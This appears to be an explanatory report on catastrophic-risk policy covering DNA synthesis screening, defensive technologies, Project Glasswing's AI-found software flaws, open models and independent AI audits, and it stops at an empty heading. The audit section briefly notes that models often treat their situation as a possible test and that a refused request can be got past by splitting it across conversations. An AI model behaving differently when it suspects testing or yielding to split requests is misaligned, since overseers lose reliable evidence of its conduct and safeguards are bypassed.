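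The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain in their published plans how they secure private weights, and would class unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident. The Act itself would not set a minimum level of protection, but the regulator would have to write minimum requirements for the plans. Companies have started to treat the problem as urgent. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into weight security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and it suggests that Anthropic did not think its existing security was good enough for the model it was about to train.

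## How does screening of synthetic DNA work?

A supplier that screens its orders checks the customer and compares the DNA sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the sequence matches one of these, a specialist looks into it, and the supplier may refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Some suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since the 2000s, but many still don't appear to. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that federally funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that screen, with the rules fully in force by October 2027. Privately funded buyers can still use any supplier.

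### Why synthesis is the chokepoint

Someone working on a virus mostly needs ordinary laboratory equipment, a published genome and considerable skill, which governments cannot easily monitor. DNA synthesis is easier to monitor because most laboratories pay a company to do it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that researchers still consider synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse, and they cite an evaluation of more than 200 other physical chokepoints.

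In 2002 scientists showed that the danger was real by chemically synthesizing poliovirus. This prompted private companies to take the first steps against misuse, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked the buyer. Later that year a US advisory board recommended focusing on the point when customers order DNA and suppliers make it. Leading suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol, and the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010.

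Even so, DNA synthesis is much less of a chokepoint than chipmaking, because one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, while there are more than 700 known DNA suppliers. Screening also does nothing about dangerous microbes already in freezers and in nature. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*).

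The best argument for screening anyway is that it costs little. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. The exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight, since it depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and nobody knows either with any precision. A break-even sum is more useful:

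smallest worthwhile cut in yearly risk = yearly cost of screening ÷ damage from one attack

Suppose screening cost a country £10 million a year and an engineered pandemic would do £1 trillion of damage. Screening would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 100,000. These figures are illustrative, but screening would be worthwhile under a wide range of others.

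### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher who wants to test a vaccine orders a 1,500-letter gene for the outer coat of a dangerous virus.

The supplier first checks the customer, as a bank does when somebody opens an account. It confirms her identity, her post at the university and the delivery address. For a more sensitive order, it may also ask to see a licence or speak to the university's biosafety officer.

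Next, software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA from dangerous pathogens or toxins. It does this piece by piece, moving a window of fixed length along the gene one letter at a time:

number of windows = length of the order − length of the window + 1

Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) on the previous American rules gives a window of 200 nucleotides, or letters, which would produce 1,301 comparisons for this gene. The new American standard of 50 nucleotides would produce 1,451. More importantly, it covers much shorter orders.

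Coincidence causes almost no false alarms, even with the shorter window. There are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, or about 10³⁰, so an unrelated gene is very unlikely to match a sequence of concern exactly. Most false alarms occur because related organisms share genes. A harmless bacterium can share many genes with a deadly relative, including genes that have nothing to do with disease, such as those for copying DNA. Suppliers can exempt sequences that technically count as being of concern but pose no known risk.

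A person then reviews the matches, although the industry and the US government once disagreed about how much of this to automate. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that the government's 2010 guidance called for checking only the closest match in a database of known sequences, while IGSC members wanted someone to read the whole list of matches. Officials acknowledged the criticism but said it would be hard to write clear criteria for sending an order to a human reviewer. An automatic rule is inexpensive and treats every customer alike, but a good reviewer can also consider what a gene does and why somebody might want it.

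In this case the software is right, because the gene does come from a dangerous virus. The reviewer therefore has to judge the researcher's purpose. If the university confirms the vaccine project and she has any permits she needs, the supplier makes the gene. If her explanation fails these checks, the supplier refuses and tells the authorities. The report lets investigators find out whether she has tried anything else.

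Finally, the supplier files the order, the screening result and its correspondence with the customer. The new American policy requires suppliers to keep these records for at least eight years. If a suspicious outbreak occurred in that time, investigators could look up who had ordered related sequences.

Screening relies on recognising danger from a DNA sequence, which AI design tools could make harder. Horvitz (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that four recently updated tools were effective overall against AI-redesigned sequences, but considers it urgent to develop other methods.

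### The American policy of November 2026

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which covers RNA as well as DNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish a list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

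To qualify, a supplier has to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It also has to check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend entirely on the company that could lose the sale.

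NIST will do most of the work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins divide the technical problem into measuring what a tool can detect and judging whether a given sequence is dangerous. To measure detection, testers give the tool sequences whose status they already know and count both misses and false alarms, because a tool that flagged everything would miss nothing but be useless. Judging the sequences themselves is harder, because biologists don't know what every gene does. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without tested methods for both jobs, compulsory screening could become a paperwork exercise. They think the methods NIST has been developing for several years are now good enough to support wider requirements.

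The strictest rules concern benchtop synthesisers. A machine will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Limited offline use will be allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. The previous rules covered only the sale of these machines.

The penalties are severe for a research policy. Compliance affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by no longer letting individual scientists buy DNA themselves.

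NSTM-6 replaces the Biden administration's April 2024 framework, which also applied only to buyers with federal funding but mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 framework was to start with 200-nucleotide screening in April 2025 and move to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months. The 50-nucleotide standard may therefore arrive as much as a year later than planned, but this time NIST will check that screeners meet it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

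### Rules in other countries

The American policy is stricter than Britain's and narrower than the European Union's proposal. The comparison below draws on Mehta and Hopkins and on *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

| | Status | Whose sales it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy in force in stages until October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Loss of research funding, False Claims Act |
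| Britain | Guidance since October 2024 | All suppliers, but only as advice | None |
| European Union | Proposal of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states, fines of up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill before parliament, stalled | Suppliers, with details left to a regulator | Offences for breaking the rules |
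| China | No national policy | None | None |

The EU's proposal would cover private buyers, whose omission is the biggest gap in the American policy. It would also require suppliers to report suspicious transactions and makers of benchtop synthesisers to build in screening. But member states would enforce it, so its strictness could vary a good deal across the EU. New Zealand's screening plan is in trouble because the government put it in a wider bill on gene technology, and the coalition parties could not agree on the parts about genetically modified organisms.

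BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two of China's major suppliers, belong to the IGSC and attest that they follow its screening protocol, although no Chinese regulator requires this. Attesting to screening is weaker evidence than letting someone test it. An international screening standard, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but it is voluntary for countries and companies.

### The gaps in coverage

About a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*, so NSTM-6 doesn't bind the people who do it. The security gap may be larger or smaller than that, because somebody planning an attack need not be doing research at all. Companies that supply customers both with and without federal funding might well screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes, since one system is simpler to run than two. But NTI points out that nothing requires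 them to, and that companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Companies that skip screening save money, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains, so a voluntary system gives them a price advantage. Zakaria and colleagues describe this as a free-rider problem, in which careful companies pay for protection that everyone enjoys. This helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. They may also favour the law because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge as a risk. Public NIST standards and outside screening services should help small suppliers, which wouldn't have to build their own systems.

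Two bipartisan bills in Congress address the private market. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in the Senate in January 2026. It was the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) presents it as a plan for comprehensive national standards. NTI sees strengths in both this bill and its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, and wants their sponsors to merge them. It recommends that a combined law cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners. Support is unusually broad, and the heads of leading AI companies joined an open letter for compulsory screening in June, according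 to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Both bills will lapse if they aren't enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for early in the next Congress. A law would last longer than NSTM-6, which a later president can change without Congress's approval.

Foreign suppliers are a bigger gap. Zakaria and colleagues cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates the protection, because some companies may screen without advertising it and the count gives small firms the same weight as market leaders. Still, interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers' suppliers did little or no screening. The usual reason was that few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis, which should be easier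 to fix than opposition.

Gronvall notes that the American policy covers only new benchtop machines, not those that laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. Earlier American guidance suggests a partial remedy. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, its expectations of manufacturers include tracking machines that change hands and selling proprietary chemicals only to legitimate users, even if nobody checked those users when they first got the machine. This would give manufacturers some control over older machines, at least those that can't run on other companies' chemicals.

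All of this depends on NIST doing its job, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts the money is certain and says NIST has a great deal to do in very little time. Suppliers can't qualify without a verified screener, so if delays at NIST left too few screeners ready by October 2027, the government would have to postpone the rules or leave funded scientists with hardly anywhere to buy DNA. Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety staff at research institutions.

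### Spreading screening through the American market

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States can spread screening around the world without a treaty. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If the United States required screening for all of those sales, foreign suppliers would have to comply or give up their largest market. Most would presumably comply, and a company that had paid for a screening system would have little reason to switch it off for other customers. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. Nearly all companies that sell screening services are also American.

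A supplier in a country with no screening law can still decide to meet American standards without either government having to negotiate. This approach avoids the need for consensus that has slowed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a good precedent for it.

But the current policy uses only part of that market power. Mehta and Hopkins wrote before NSTM-6 appeared, and their argument depends on rules for the whole American market. They cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life sciences research. If DNA purchases follow the same pattern, the policy directly covers about 22–30% of the world's purchases (75% of 30–40%). The real figure is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies are among the biggest buyers and spend mainly their own money. Much more of the argument would apply under a law like S. 3741.

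Even a complete American law would have little influence on suppliers without American customers, including many of the small companies that now do no screening. Zakaria and colleagues worry that governments could drive such companies away by requiring advanced methods from the start. They would rather have each supplier begin with basic sequence and customer checks and improve from there. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, developed a screening tool called the Common Mechanism partly for this purpose, and based it in Switzerland so that the tool wouldn't look like any one government's project.

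A strict American standard suits large exporters of synthetic DNA, which can meet it and have a commercial reason to do so. A small company that sells only in its own region needs cheap tools and a clear local rule, and it might ignore an American standard.

### The targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, published a strategy for the field in June 2026. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) restates the targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Legitimate customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, and public information shouldn't reveal which companies have weak checks.

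The second target presumably refers only to companies that screen, since the others can't identify anything. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed the test, about 72% of all companies would have effective screening. That would be a large improvement on the 69 suppliers with publicly identifiable screening today, but more than a quarter of companies would still lack effective screening. Outsiders will also find it hard to measure progress if companies keep the details of their checks private, as they have good reason to do.

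Monrad and colleagues call NSTM-6 a big step towards their goals, but they say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. They also accept that advances in AI and biology could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. They have started a programme on other points in the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more money to go into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

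## Can widely shared defences replace control?

Widely shared defences can replace some controls, but only where defenders can put them in place before a dangerous capability spreads. Clean indoor air would reduce the spread of any airborne virus, including one made by someone who evaded DNA screening, and a software flaw is harmless once everyone has patched it. Most of the necessary tools already exist, but few places have installed them widely. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start, and in it AI found software flaws much faster than people could fix them.

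### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. "Decentralized" means preferring protection that needs no central operator. An air filter qualifies because it works for whoever plugs it in, while a system that tracks everyone's movements to stop an outbreak does not, even if it saves as many lives.

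Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free societies need defence to be easy, because where attacking is easier, people either fight constantly or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. He also criticizes enthusiasts who want to spread AI widely without favouring defence. In his view, this approach might prevent a dictatorship but would leave everyone exposed to the next catastrophe.

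He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Sensors detect the virus early, buildings filter their air, and about 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. A disease that might have been five times worse than Covid disappears in two months. This is fiction, but the arithmetic behind it is reasonable because partial measures multiply:

new infections per case = *R* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

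If each case would otherwise infect three people, clean air prevents half of transmission, and masks and isolation prevent 40% of the rest, then each case infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. With a virus as contagious as measles, where each case would otherwise infect 12 or more people, the two measures together would still leave each case infecting at least 3.6 others, and the outbreak would grow.

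### Liability and an emergency brake

The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said that building all these defences might take half a century, while AI might match humans in three years and reach superintelligence three years later. If they are right, speeding up protection isn't enough, and governments also have to slow the dangerous work.

He proposes two ways to do this. One is legal liability for the people who use AI and the companies that develop or offer it. He prefers this to rules based on training costs, which he thinks fit today's technology too closely. He also suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. This incentive is strong but harsh, because a hospital could owe enormous damages over a flaw in software it didn't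 write. Liability also does little to deter anyone who doesn't expect to be around to pay.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would contain a part that stops it unless three international bodies sign a permit every week. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. A permit would work for all chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

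Better algorithms would make up for a cut of that size in about 15 months to two and a half years, at the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need chips to discover better algorithms. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since he expects that in five years a laptop will do what now takes a supercomputer. The brake also fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc, because three organisations would control a switch for most of the world's AI. Buterin defends it by arguing that if limits are necessary, they should bind everyone equally.

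### Cleaning the air

Someone with a respiratory infection breathes out tiny droplets that can float for hours. An air purifier pulls them through a mat of fibres, where they stick. High-efficiency filters catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres wide, which are among the hardest to catch, so the main limit is how much air the fan can move. Engineers often estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation:

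chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

The dose is proportional to the infectious material in the room divided by the flow of clean air. If a pupil has a 20% chance of catching a virus during a day in class, doubling the flow of clean air lowers that chance to about 10.6%, and doubling the flow again lowers it to about 5.4%.

Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the 2021–22 school year. The risk of Covid infection was at least 74% lower in rooms with mechanical ventilation, which supplies fresh air instead of filtering the air already there. But only 316 classrooms had it, and their schools may have differed in other ways.

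Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes. Traditional lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim them across the top of a room and rely on circulating air to carry microbes into the light. In a 2009 experiment, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to cages of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% of those breathing air piped in while the ward's ultraviolet lamps were on.

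Far-UVC, a newer type of germicidal ultraviolet light, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can shine directly on people. Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it in 2022 by releasing bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber. The lamps cut the airborne bacteria by 98%, about as much as replacing the room's air 184 times an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and makes good ventilation more important.

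Results in occupied buildings have been weaker. In 2025, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported a randomised trial of germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections fell by about 9% on the main measure, which could easily have been chance, though a secondary analysis found a clearer fall of about 12%. Lamps in one room do much less for people who also share air in several others. In this trial, the lamps were in shared areas, and residents could still catch infections from staff and visitors in their bedrooms.

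### Detection, protective equipment and vaccines

People shed viruses into sewers, often before they see a doctor. Most wastewater programmes look for particular known pathogens, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. This takes a lot of sequencing because most of the material comes from bacteria. If one fragment in 100 million belongs to the new virus and analysts need ten of them to be confident, they would have to read about a billion fragments.

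In San Diego, Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues found new Covid variants in wastewater up to 14 days before they appeared in patients' samples. If an outbreak doubles every three days, it is about 25 times smaller when found 14 days earlier. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children boosters before anyone there had developed paralysis. In both cases scientists were looking for a known virus, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

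Respirators protect people by filtering air through a tight seal around the face. An N95 catches at least 95% of particles, and reusable rubber models can take better filters and last for years. Evidence from whole communities is mostly about ordinary masks. Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages with about 342,000 adults. Promoting masks raised their use from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic Covid infections by about 9%. The 9% figure measures the effect of promotion, so it understates how much a mask protects someone who wears one all the time. Even with promotion, many people didn't wear one, which is a problem for any plan that depends on volunteers.

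Vaccines protect people directly but arrive late. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to reduce this to 100 days by preparing prototypes for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a vaccine within 100 days could have saved about 8.3 million lives during the Covid pandemic. Yet an outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every three days would pass 100 million cases in 60 days if nothing slowed it. Clean air, masks and early detection are therefore needed to limit the outbreak until a 100-day vaccine is ready.

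The costs below are approximate.

| Defence | Cost | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | About $100 for a home-made unit, several hundred for a good commercial one | Common in hospitals, patchy in schools and offices |
| Germicidal ultraviolet | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a fixture | Long used in some tuberculosis wards; far-UVC is still uncommon |
| Wastewater monitoring | About $125 million a year for the US national system in 2025 | Covers over two-fifths of Americans, mostly with tests for known pathogens |
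| Reusable respirators | $20–50 each | Some hospitals and factories |
| Fast vaccines | CEPI's plan for 2022–26 called for $3.5 billion | Prototypes for some virus families; the US cancelled 22 mRNA projects in August 2025 |

A $30 respirator for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, far less than the damage from a pandemic. Cleaning indoor air should also prevent some ordinary colds and flu, so it is worth doing even if no attack ever comes. Air-cleaning equipment has spread slowly partly because building owners pay for it while the people inside get most of the benefit.

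### Project Glasswing's head start

Software defenders have an advantage that builders lack, because a developer can write a fix once and send it to everyone. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

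Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The original partners had therefore had largely exclusive access to this class of model for about nine weeks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that Anthropic merged the project into a system with three levels of access in October.

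Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where progress was much slower. Somebody has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, check that no fix exists and write to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

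In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's June review partly supports him, because it found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

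The backlog had grown by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

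But comparing 217 with 37,966 is misleading, because most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. In September it listed 202 while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, as Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. That is about one in eight, slightly lower than in May, when about one in seven reported serious flaws had patches.

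Some of the unpatched flaws matter less than they first seemed to. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. He still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, though his employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck knows of only two catalogued flaws from Anthropic's work that attackers have used. This may mean that defenders acted before attackers could, or that most of the flaws were never much use to an attacker.

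The project helped well-staffed companies most, since they could fix their own code. Customers of a related Anthropic product used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers will soon have less time to fix theirs, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A short wait makes sense if attackers' models can find the same flaws, but it doesn't give volunteers more help.

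### What hurried patching cost

The clearest damage from hurried patching followed another company's discovery. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites (Forlini, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, 2026). On 21 October, governments and other organisations in Europe and the United States took sites offline while they installed updates (AsiaOne, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, 2026).

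On 17 November a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went down during maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). He has since warned that there will be more interruptions (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*).

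Several banks also had trouble that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the banking outages to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave the same explanation (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). JPMorgan Chase described its own problem only as a software bug.

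Patching doesn't explain all of that month's outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that a malfunction in the aviation regulator's network caused the four-hour halt to American flights on 13 November, and officials have not linked it to flaws found by AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

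Fixing security flaws is expensive even when no one exploits them. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 staff already doing this work. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, though that sum also includes work on money-laundering rules.

Patching slowly is also risky. Google has found that attackers use AI to analyse patches and work out which flaw each one fixes, so publishing a patch helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that patching is like closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. This is plausible for old code, but companies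 are also writing new code quickly, and some of it will have flaws.

### Open models and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rely much more on resilience than on restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. This would give society time to adapt.

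They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent much misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but a spam filter or browser can detect the suspicious link. These defences work whichever model the attacker used. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies would also create single points of failure and leave fewer people able to study the technology.

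Open-weight models fit this approach well. Researchers can examine them, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can withdraw them. The last advantage mattered in 2026, when, as Kobie notes, the US government banned exports of Mythos and Fable for three weeks. A foreign bank that depended on either model for its defences would have had good reason to want an open one.

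The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the release cannot be undone. Developers who are uncertain about a model's dangers therefore have a reason to delay, since they can still publish the weights later. The argument is weaker when an equally capable open model already exists, because another release adds little risk.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a compromise in 2025. She argued that restricting AI can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. But there is a delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when almost anyone can get that ability. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to build defences.

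Defenders have little time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 study. The strongest open models now come from China and are still some months behind. These gaps are in general ability, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

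Three months is about as long as the old 90-day disclosure window, and long enough to write a patch for most flaws if somebody is available to do it. It is slightly less time than CEPI hopes to need for a vaccine, and far too little to improve the air in a country's schools. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow organisations also weakens their case here, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take years to adopt defences against it, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

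### When defenders have the advantage

The offence-defence balance is how cheap it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. It can change as a technology improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the same improvement can help attackers at first and defenders later. Software is a good example. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them independently, and defenders fix a share *r* of what they find in time. Then:

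flaws open to attackers = *N* × *x* × (1 − *r* × *x*)

If defenders fix every flaw they find (*r* = 1), attackers can use a quarter of the flaws when both sides' tools find half of them, and none when the tools find them all, so better AI eventually makes the program safe. But if defenders fix only one in eight, as in the November figures for open-source code, the share open to attackers rises from about 47% to 88% as the tools go from finding half the flaws to finding all of them. Whenever *r* is below a half, improving both sides' tools leaves attackers with more flaws to use.

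Real defenders should do somewhat better than in this calculation, because they can search first, both sides tend to find the same easy flaws, and many of the flaws now awaiting patches will eventually get them. Buterin also hopes for progress in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification and could rule out many flaws before release. Still, judging by the calculation, paying people to fix open-source code would do more good now than another model that finds flaws. With enough people fixing code, spreading defensive AI widely is a sensible alternative to keeping it scarce.

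An engineered virus is much harder to defend against. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a biological design tool that helps make a virus more contagious. Defenders can't fix this with a software update, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time. An attacker needs only one virus that works, so defenders need protection in every crowded place. Most would-be attackers still lack the laboratory skill, but a better tool might lower that barrier long before any country had finished fitting its buildings with filters.

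Defences could change this balance too, because filtered air and respirators work against airborne viruses that nobody has seen before. But they have to be in place before an outbreak, and they do little against germs that spread through food or touch. Until they are common, a country that relaxed DNA screening or published dangerous biological models would be counting on protection it doesn't yet have.

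## What can independent audits of AI companies establish?

An independent audit can establish whether an AI company followed its own safety rules and whether its tests support the results it published. Current audits cannot rule out deliberate concealment by the company. They also provide weaker evidence than they used to of how a model normally behaves, because recent models often treat their situation as a possible test. Most audits are still voluntary. Companies also usually choose their own auditors, which a trial in India suggests is a serious mistake.

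### What an audit adds

Developers test their own models and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. They choose the tests and decide what to leave out. Outsiders can also test the product, but most have the same access as any customer. They can't tell whether the company repeated a test until it got a good result, or whether its staff are using a more capable version with fewer safeguards.

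*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to this private information so they can check the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards as well as its own policies. Outside standards matter because a company can easily follow a weak safety plan. If the plan covers only biological weapons, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the company carried it out even though nobody tested the model for cyberattacks.

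The paper also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still help someone who splits the request between several conversations. Good security around the public product is weak evidence of how well the company guards the model's weights.

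Companies run many versions of their models at once. If one of 20 versions lacks proper safeguards, an auditor who examines five at random will miss it three times out of four.

### The four assurance levels

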